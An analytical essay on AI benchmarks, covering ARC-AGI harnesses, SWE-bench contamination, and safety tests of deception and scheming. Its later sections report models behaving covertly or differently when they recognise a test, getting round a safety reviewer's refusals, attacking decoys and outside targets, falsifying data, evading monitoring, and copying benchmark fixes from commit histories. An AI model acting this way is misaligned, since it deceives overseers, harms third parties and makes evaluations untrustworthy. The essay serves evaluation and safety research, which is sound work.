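Chollet describes two ways developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply unlimited practice. With enough recorded situations from a video game, for instance, a program could play well just by finding the one most like its current situation and copying the action stored with it.

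OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It was also limited to a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. To make this precise, he considers the shortest computer program that could do a task well enough, and asks where the information in that program comes from.

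The system's priors are the share of this information that it has before training. Its experience is the share that practice supplies, counting only what is relevant to the task and new to the learner. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. Each task then contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

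to the system's intelligence, which is an average over many tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Suppose two systems play a new game equally well. System A starts with 20 per cent of the information it needs, gets 30 per cent from practice and has to work out the other 50 per cent. Its result, per unit of skill, is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. System B starts with 60 per cent, also gets 30 per cent from practice, and has to work out only 10 per cent. Its result is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. (The three shares needn't always add up to 100 per cent.)

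Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offers the definition mainly as a guide to designing tests. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, practice material should be limited, and the designer should list the knowledge that the test assumes.

The earlier formula for inflation shows why testing with unfamiliar tasks should work. If training covered none of the test's task types, p is zero and scores can rise only through transfer, so the goal ability must have risen at least as much as the score. But the formula assumes that practice transfers equally to every unpractised task. If developers train on tasks that closely resemble those in the test, the score can still rise more than the ability.

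### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three input grids, each paired with the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has three attempts to draw the output exactly, including its size. The puzzles require no language, only ideas that psychologists think people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

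Developers could train on 400 puzzles. Another 400 were public but meant for evaluation, and 200 were private. Every puzzle was different, so a system could learn the format and the basic ideas from the training puzzles but not the answers to the others.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle the test. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5 per cent on it and 90.4 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize is the non-profit that runs the tests, and Chollet co-founded it. The news site The Decoder attributes the high scores on both tests largely to software that people built around the models.

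The foundation replaced grids with games in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that people designed, with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports 135 games, 25 of them public. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, and the penalty is squared, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the marks.

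When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, models failed partly because they kept comparing the new games to old ones. GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect in one game but went on considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of following this up.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The scores came from running the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the test software that passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's reasoning from one request to the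 next and to condense long conversations.

OpenAI had already shown how much these features matter by turning them on for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with the two features | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
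| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same, and says the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8. The nearest match for the 99.9 is Sol's 38.3, although OpenAI ran that test itself. Both of these comparisons show a large improvement. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's two scores on 28 October 2026.

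A harness can also contain knowledge of the test. According to The Decoder, a model with one handmade harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's makers knew and zero on an unfamiliar game. Such a harness is narrow preparation built into software. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who rejects harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

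By that rule, the score of 99.9 is legitimate, and it is probably the better guide to what Astra can do for customers who use those features. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a disadvantage that human players don't. The score of 62.7 is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all used the same harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with extended reasoning turned off, so remembering earlier work seems to matter more in these games than thinking longer about each move.

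### Whether developers trained for the games

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised "how efficiently it learns". But the number of actions measures only how much experience Astra needed within each game. Someone who has played thousands of puzzle games will also work out a new one quickly. The score leaves out everything the learner brings to the test, which Chollet's definition includes.

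Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since March, and they could have built similar games for reinforcement learning without seeing any of the private ones. The best evidence about this concerns Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with the model's score on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about level with two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

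Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less.

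The scoring rule may explain some of the difference. A model that cuts its actions from four times the human baseline to twice raises its score for that level from about 6 to 25 per cent. The same improvement would look much smaller on a test that counted only completed levels. So Opus 5 probably did get better at unfamiliar puzzle games, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor guide to how much. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Researchers would need Anthropic's training records, or results from many more games of different kinds, to find out how much of the gain came from practising similar games.

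### Setting the distance between practice and test

*GDPevo*, the benchmark for agents that learn from experience, shows how to make a test unfamiliar but still close enough to the training for the practice to help.

Each group of ten tasks is set in one business, such as a company with an employee database. The business has its own rules about, for example, which sponsors get priority, who is excluded by a blacklist and when an invoice expires. An agent can't know these rules from general knowledge. The designers spread them over five training tasks, then combine them differently in five test tasks. A test task might need both the priority rule and the blacklist rule, although no training task used them together. An agent that only copied an earlier solution would get one of the two rules wrong.

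The designers also checked the distance by experiment. They kept a group only if a trial agent scored roughly 40 to 60 per cent on the test tasks without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying the training tasks with their answers, and still scored below 80. The first condition rules out groups that an agent can solve with general knowledge, and the second rules out groups whose rules are impossible or too easy to learn.

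In the main experiment, training raised scores by up to 16 points. But the designers had excluded groups in which studying the answers didn't help, which partly guaranteed some gain. Agents that studied correct answers improved most reliably, but what they learned sometimes lowered their scores in other groups. What agents learned from the scores of their own attempts carried over better.

An evaluator could extend this method by using several tests, each less like the training tasks than the one before. The first might combine practised rules in new ways, the next might add a few unpractised rules, and the last might use a different company. How quickly any advantage from training shrinks across these tests would show how far the practice transfers.

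### What private, rotating and newly invented tests cost

| Kind of test | What it prevents | Main cost | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the questions, unless they leak | Outsiders can't inspect them | Practise on published examples in the same format |
| Rotating questions | Long use of leaked questions | Each new set has to match the old one in difficulty | Practise the type of question, which stays the same |
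| A newly invented kind of task | Practice on that type, at first | Designers' time and trials with people | Prepare for it once the format is known |

A private test requires trust in whoever runs it. Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk that if the private ARC-AGI-3 games leaked, AI companies could train on them. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's computers, so they can't be kept completely secret. An outside academic panel audits ARC Prize's testing. The audit is more important because ARC Prize takes sponsorship from five AI companies.

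Regularly replacing a test's questions used to take a lot of work, but AI agents can now write new ones quickly. Agents produced 120 more tasks for GDPevo in under two days. However, a single procedure tends to produce questions of a single type. Chollet avoided generating most of his puzzles by program because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve everything it produced. Agents may produce more varied tasks than a fixed program does, but developers can still practise on tasks from the same pipeline.

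Inventing a new kind of task gives the strongest evidence but costs the most. ARC Prize hired game designers and tested about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 each for a 90-minute session. At just one session per person, that is about $57,500 before bonuses. The games also didn't stay unfamiliar for long, as the best score on the standard harness rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in just over five months.

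Someone choosing a model for their own work can avoid most of these problems because they don't need a public ranking or a score that stays comparable for years. A few dozen new tasks from their own unpublished files may be enough.

### Whether any test can measure general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, criticizes benchmarks that are presented as measures of general ability. It compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. At the end of his visit, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper argues that any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people chose from a particular point of view, and that no such collection can represent an open-ended world. Raji, Bender and colleagues prefer tests of tightly defined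 tasks, such as machine translation, where researchers can check whether the test matches the real job.

A finite test can still support a conclusion about a larger set, as Koretz's 40 words did for a vocabulary of 11,000. But Koretz could draw his words from a dictionary, and nobody has a list of all the tasks that intelligence might be useful for. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a high ARC-AGI-3 score measures general intelligence, but much weaker against the claim that Astra can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, because the private games are a reasonable sample of such games.

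Chollet accepts part of this. He thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, so any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks. He also thinks a good benchmark should show how well its scores predict success at real work. ARC Prize similarly says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work.

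Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that, after enormous amounts of training, a system might learn as quickly as people without adapting the way they do, and a test that records only speed would not reveal the difference. This is a reasonable doubt about Astra's low action counts. Still, if a system kept learning quickly across many new kinds of task, the doubt would matter less for predicting what it could do next.

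Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A chess player who wants her games analysed should use a strong chess program, even if it can't do anything else. How a system acquired its skill matters more when the task can change, as it did for OpenAI Five when ordinary players tried strategies it couldn't handle.

Developers might also build broad ability by training for one kind of task after another. Ning expects something like this for interactive puzzles. He points out that coding models first mastered simple benchmarks, then frequently updated competitions, and have now become useful coding agents. If this pattern continues, training could become broad overall even if each step is narrow. Such a system would still depend on transfer to handle a job that nobody had trained it for.

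## Safety tests of behaviour that training has targeted

Developers also test how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users or takes unauthorised actions. The score is usually the rate of bad behaviour, so lower is better. A model that deceives people elsewhere could pass by being honest during the test. Tests of ability mostly lack this weakness, because a model that can't do algebra can't pass an algebra test by pretending.

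A low rate of deception in a safety test is weaker evidence of honesty elsewhere if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Suppose a model deceives users 20 per cent of the time in each of 100 types of situation, and its developer trains it on the 10 types in the test until it stops deceiving users in them. If the training doesn't transfer, the test rate is zero, but the average across all 100 types is still 18 per cent. If the model had not been trained on those 10 types, a rate of zero would suggest that it was honest in most of the other 90 too. A high rate after training is still informative, because a model that deceives users in situations it was trained on will probably do no better in the others.

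### Selecting a model and training it against the test

A developer can also use a test without training on it, by testing finished models and discarding those that fail. Suppose a developer has made 100 models by different methods, of which 20 are honest and 80 deceive users in some situations. If 90 per cent of the honest models and 15 per cent of the deceptive ones pass the test, 18 honest and 12 deceptive models remain. If the developer releases one of these 30 at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is honest.

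Now suppose the developer trains all 100 models until they pass. If the training removes only the deception that the test can detect, all 100 models pass but only 20 are honest, so a passing model has a 20 per cent chance of being honest, the same as with no test. Training matches selection only if it makes 40 of the 80 deceptive models honest. Even then, the developer can't tell which 60 are honest, because every model passes.

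Selecting models by their test results puts less pressure on the test than training on those results, because selection leaves each model as it was, while training changes the model in whatever way improves the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument by comparing two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. The other puts the sentence on a poster with the offer, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

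Selection can't yield an honest model if there are none, and it helps little if they are rare and the test is weak. In the post's example, 1 per cent of the models are good, and good models are twice as likely as the others to pass the test. Selection then raises the chance of getting a good model from 1 to 2 per cent. A commenter adds that the methods may either all work or all fail.

Developers also seldom pick at random, since they use each result to decide what to try next. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises a developer's system card (its published report on a model's safety) for describing a process in which the developer ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model and used the results to guide its training. This process ensures that the released model passes the tests. It falls between selection and training, and each further round brings it closer to training.

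### Training two models against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study that kept its tests well separate from its training scenarios. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers used covert actions as a proxy for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

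Researchers trained two existing reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on one kind of covert action. Each scenario gave the model a rule and a task it couldn't finish without secretly breaking that rule. The right response was to refuse and report the conflict. The researchers also added nearly identical scenarios with an honest solution, so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*).

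The researchers first put a short set of rules against deception in the prompt and collected the model's attempts. They kept the attempts in which the model behaved well and cited the rules in its reasoning, then fine-tuned the model on those attempts with the rules removed from the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded good actions regardless of the reasoning.

The tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, built by different researchers using different methods. They covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and other faults, in settings from software work to strategic games. They shared little with the training beyond the general subject of dishonesty. OpenAI also used a test based on conversations typical of real use.

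| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions in the 26 evaluations, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions in the 26 evaluations, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows show a thirtyfold improvement. Since the rate on the training scenarios fell to about zero, narrow training seems to have transferred almost completely. But deception in realistic conversations, the closest of these tests to what users will meet, fell by only a little more than half. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

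The low rates also come from a strict count, which included a covert action only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the intention. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates. In the remaining failures, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them but broke them anyway. In rare cases a model invented a rule, such as one requiring it to lie.

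The improvement mostly persisted through later training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that after further training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor. The training against covert actions largely suppressed this goal, but when the researchers searched further, they still found cases in which the model pursued it.

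### When a model recognises the test

Hobbhahn points out that the model may have produced these results because it learned not to deceive people, or because it learned to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. Only the first would help in real use, and a test that the model can recognise as a test can't show which it learned.

There is some evidence for the second. After the training, the share of cases in which the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. The researchers also edited o3's reasoning, and covert actions became more common when they removed these remarks and less common when they added them.

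The models' stated recognition of being tested can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every case where it mentioned a test, its rate after training would have been at most 4.9 per cent (0.4 + 4.5), still far below the 13 per cent before training. It remains unclear how much recognition that doesn't appear in the reasoning contributed. Recognition may also grow without safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, remarks about being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

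*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much this could matter. A model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, and a regulator will accept up to 10 per cent in real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when nothing suggests a test, the real rate is 25 per cent. Repeating the same test would only measure the 5 per cent more precisely.

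Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found them on about 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that unspoken recognition is much more common than spoken recognition. The spoken rate they cite, about 9 per cent, comes from a different test, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

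### Tests that automated researchers did not optimise

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They studied ten faults, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next.

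The agents knew which benchmark scores they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions. The researchers held out another benchmark, and the agents knew nothing specific about it. The last test was Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke, over several turns, bad behaviour in another.

| Test | How the study used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per fault | The agents optimised their scores | Closed 26 to 96% of the gap to a perfect score |
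| Held-out benchmark | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten faults |
| Petri, main experiments | Nobody optimised it or used it to choose a method | The chosen method beat the untrained model on almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Petri, experiments on larger models | The agents optimised its score | Large improvements, but on the test they were optimising |

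The held-out result in the table is fair because it is for the method that did best on the optimised benchmarks, before the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose anything. They then used that benchmark to choose a method, and Petri was the only test they had not used to optimise or choose it. The improvements on Petri are therefore the study's best evidence that the agents did more than fit their benchmarks.

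That evidence comes from tests similar to the optimised ones. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks, and they used Petri to test that mechanism too. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so their deception result doesn't show that a remedy for one helps with the other. For power seeking, the held-out test used different games from the same collection.

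Breadth mattered here as well. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The training may have reduced abilities that the safety tests don't measure. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all ten.

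In one experiment on larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 per cent of the gap on the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent. Since Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, the result is only weak evidence that the two models would behave almost equally well elsewhere.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an automated researcher's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer because it uses benchmarks to determine which methods work. But benchmarks also miss some flaws, and a method that exploits such a gap will score as well as a real improvement.

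### Separating training from testing in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how some of its safety tests relate to the model's training. OpenAI added much of this explanation six days after publishing the card. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three tests run without the safeguards normally used with the models.

| Bad behaviour tested | Relation to Astra's training | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
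|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI built the test after training | 5% | 0% |
| Getting round warnings and access limits | OpenAI built the test after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a decoy outside the assigned security task | OpenAI built no decoy scenarios for training, but penalised cheating on other tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

If a test is built after training, the model can't have trained on its scenarios, but it may have trained on similar ones. OpenAI says it trained Astra to use common sense when working as an agent, but the system card doesn't show how closely that training resembled the tests. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI instead took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model that had not produced any training data.

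The decoy test found no attacks by Astra on anything outside its task, but an external test of the same behaviour found some. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

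Astra often considered in its reasoning that the institute's environment might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. Recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make the model look less safe, if the model does things in an apparent simulation that it wouldn't do in reality.

Apollo Research tested Astra for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41 per cent of cases at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading or monitoring much like contaminated tests. OpenAI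 also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when told to, so a lack of visible warning signs is less reassuring than it used to be.

### Improving behaviour without using up the tests

A realistic scenario is useful for both training and testing, but training on it makes it a much weaker test. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, OpenAI could have trained Astra on reconstructions of the incident, which might have made a repeat less likely. It built the decoy test instead, so Astra's zero on that test is evidence that more general lessons from its training carried over. A developer that knows of a dangerous fault may reasonably decide to train on it anyway, but will then need another test.

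Suppose a developer has 40 kinds of realistic scenario, trains on 30 and keeps a random 10 for testing. If the model behaves well in all ten, it could still fail in about a quarter of all such kinds, since a model with that failure rate would pass all ten about one time in 20. Keeping 30 for testing would lower that failure rate to about 10 per cent, but would leave only ten kinds to train on.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers already train on many measures partly related to good behaviour, so they should decide which to train on and which to reserve for testing. How well they can check the result depends on the measures they reserve. This advice is more useful than a rule against ever training on a safety measure, because a developer who followed that rule strictly could hardly teach a model to behave well.

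Several of these studies show ways to keep a measure out of training. Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate computer account that the agents couldn't read. In the 2025 study, one team built the training scenarios and another built the tests, although both teams had access to both. Outside institutes can bring tests that the developer has never seen, but three days of access limits what they can find. Private and rotating tests also help, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

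Developers can also reserve a model's written reasoning for testing. Hobbhahn wants as little training pressure on it as possible, because a model rewarded for good-sounding reasoning may learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. His team did not base rewards on the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but did select for it in the earlier fine-tuning, which he acknowledges put some pressure on the reasoning.

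A held-out test also loses value if a developer keeps retraining a model until a version passes it. A system card could therefore report how many versions took each test and whether the results changed the training.

Real work can supply new tests continually. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point, with simulated responses from the software tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of its runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. The comparison depends on the monitor's judgement, and staff use may differ from customers' use.

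## A worked judgement of coding benchmark scores

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best models' score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The paper criticises the benchmark and doesn't claim that programming ability rose as much. But people often read a higher benchmark score as an equal rise in ability, so suppose someone makes that claim here.

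### What a task contains

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Users report faults or ask for features there in posts called issues. A programmer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

A SWE-bench task recreates one of these fixes. The model gets the code as it was before the fix and a description of the problem, and writes a change, called a patch. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The other set passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

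SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories. SWE-bench Pro is newer and harder. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 repositories, and another 276 come from the unpublished code of 18 start-ups. The original solutions change about 107 lines in four files on average.

One reasonable definition of "programming ability" is the ability to make changes that a project's maintainers would accept, in any common kind of software. That includes work these tasks leave out, such as deciding what to build, asking about an unclear request and revising code after a reviewer objects. A narrower claim would be that models have become better at resolving issues someone has already described.

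### Two scores from different set-ups

The 23.3 per cent was GPT-5's score in the first run, in September 2025, when each model could take at most 50 turns. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's own results page, now lists GPT-5 at 41.8 per cent with 250 turns and no limit on cost. An earlier rerun on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page gave 36.3 per cent. So between 13 and 18 of the 57 points can come from loosening the limits on the same model.

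Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a secondary source, attributes the 80.3 per cent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's own harness. Scale's highest score is 61.5 per cent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but Scale's list doesn't include Fable 5. The 80.3 per cent is about 39 points above the score from GPT-5's longer run. That gap can be attributed to better models, though some of it may be due to Anthropic's harness.

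Some models also looked up the answers in the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions this way. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0.

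About 55 of the model's 87 points came from tasks where it retrieved the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points without retrieved fixes, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided. This account is second-hand, and the test was run by a company with a competing model. We also can't tell from it how much copying helped GPT-5 or Fable 5.

### What is known about the training

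The best public evidence on training exposure concerns the older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered from training. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks, so we can't work out how much this contamination raised the scores.

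GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, but the description didn't. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of the software.

For SWE-bench Pro, Scale chose public repositories whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on them. When OpenAI tested the benchmark for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI published that result in February 2026, before Fable 5 came out.

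None of this rules out training on the test task. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) lists many systems that turn GitHub histories into automatically graded tasks, including one meant to produce millions of practice environments. Without developers' training records, we should assume their models have been trained on tasks like these.

### Faulty questions distort scores differently

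OpenAI's July audit of SWE-bench Pro began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

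| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't specify | Too low, because correct patches fail |
| The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Too low |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests check too little of the requested change | Too high, because incomplete patches pass |

The engineers chose the last fault as the main one in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A separate audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures once we leave out the tests that check too little.

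Most of these faults lower scores, whereas narrow training raises them. An evaluator can fix the faults by deleting or repairing the broken tasks, but a model that has practised resolving issues will keep its advantage on the sound ones.

Even if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, they cannot explain the whole rise. The assumption least favourable to progress is that GPT-5 passed none of the broken tasks and Fable 5 passed them all. GPT-5's 41.8 points would then all come from sound tasks, so it would have solved 41.8 ÷ 70, or 60 per cent, of those. Fable 5 would have earned 50.3 points from sound tasks, or 72 per cent of them, which is still a rise of 12 points. If the two models instead passed the same share of broken tasks, the rise on sound ones was 55 points.

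Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since a perfect score on the rest would give it only 70 per cent. Lax tests would explain some of these passes. On the others, it may have inferred the missing detail from nearby code, guessed it, or known the original fix.

*Longtail-SWE* shows how much bad tests can understate a model's ability. On 63 tasks, Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired the tests without changing the descriptions, then regraded the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 had already written. The model's score rose from 29.1 to 67.2 per cent. Opus 5.5 had helped with some of the repairs, so the repaired tests may have favoured its reading of the tasks. But Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model, didn't help with the repairs, and its score also doubled, from 15.2 to 31.0 per cent.

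### Private code, new tasks and other languages

Scale's private tasks are a good check on contamination because the start-ups never published their code. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* copied Scale's private results on 14 September 2026. The table combines these results with the public scores and Wombatech's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on private code.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
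| GPT-5, first run (2025) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5 by 36 points on public code and by 28 or 29 on private code. Muse Spark 1.1 beat GPT-5 by 38 points on public code and 37 on private code, and Opus 4.6 beat it by 29 and 32. The private gains are therefore between 80 and 113 per cent of the public ones, though each score has a margin of error of several points. The newer models used a different harness from GPT-5's first run, which exaggerates both the public and private gains but matters less when we compare them with each other. Memory of public code is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. Practice on the same type of task still could, because the private tasks are of that type too.

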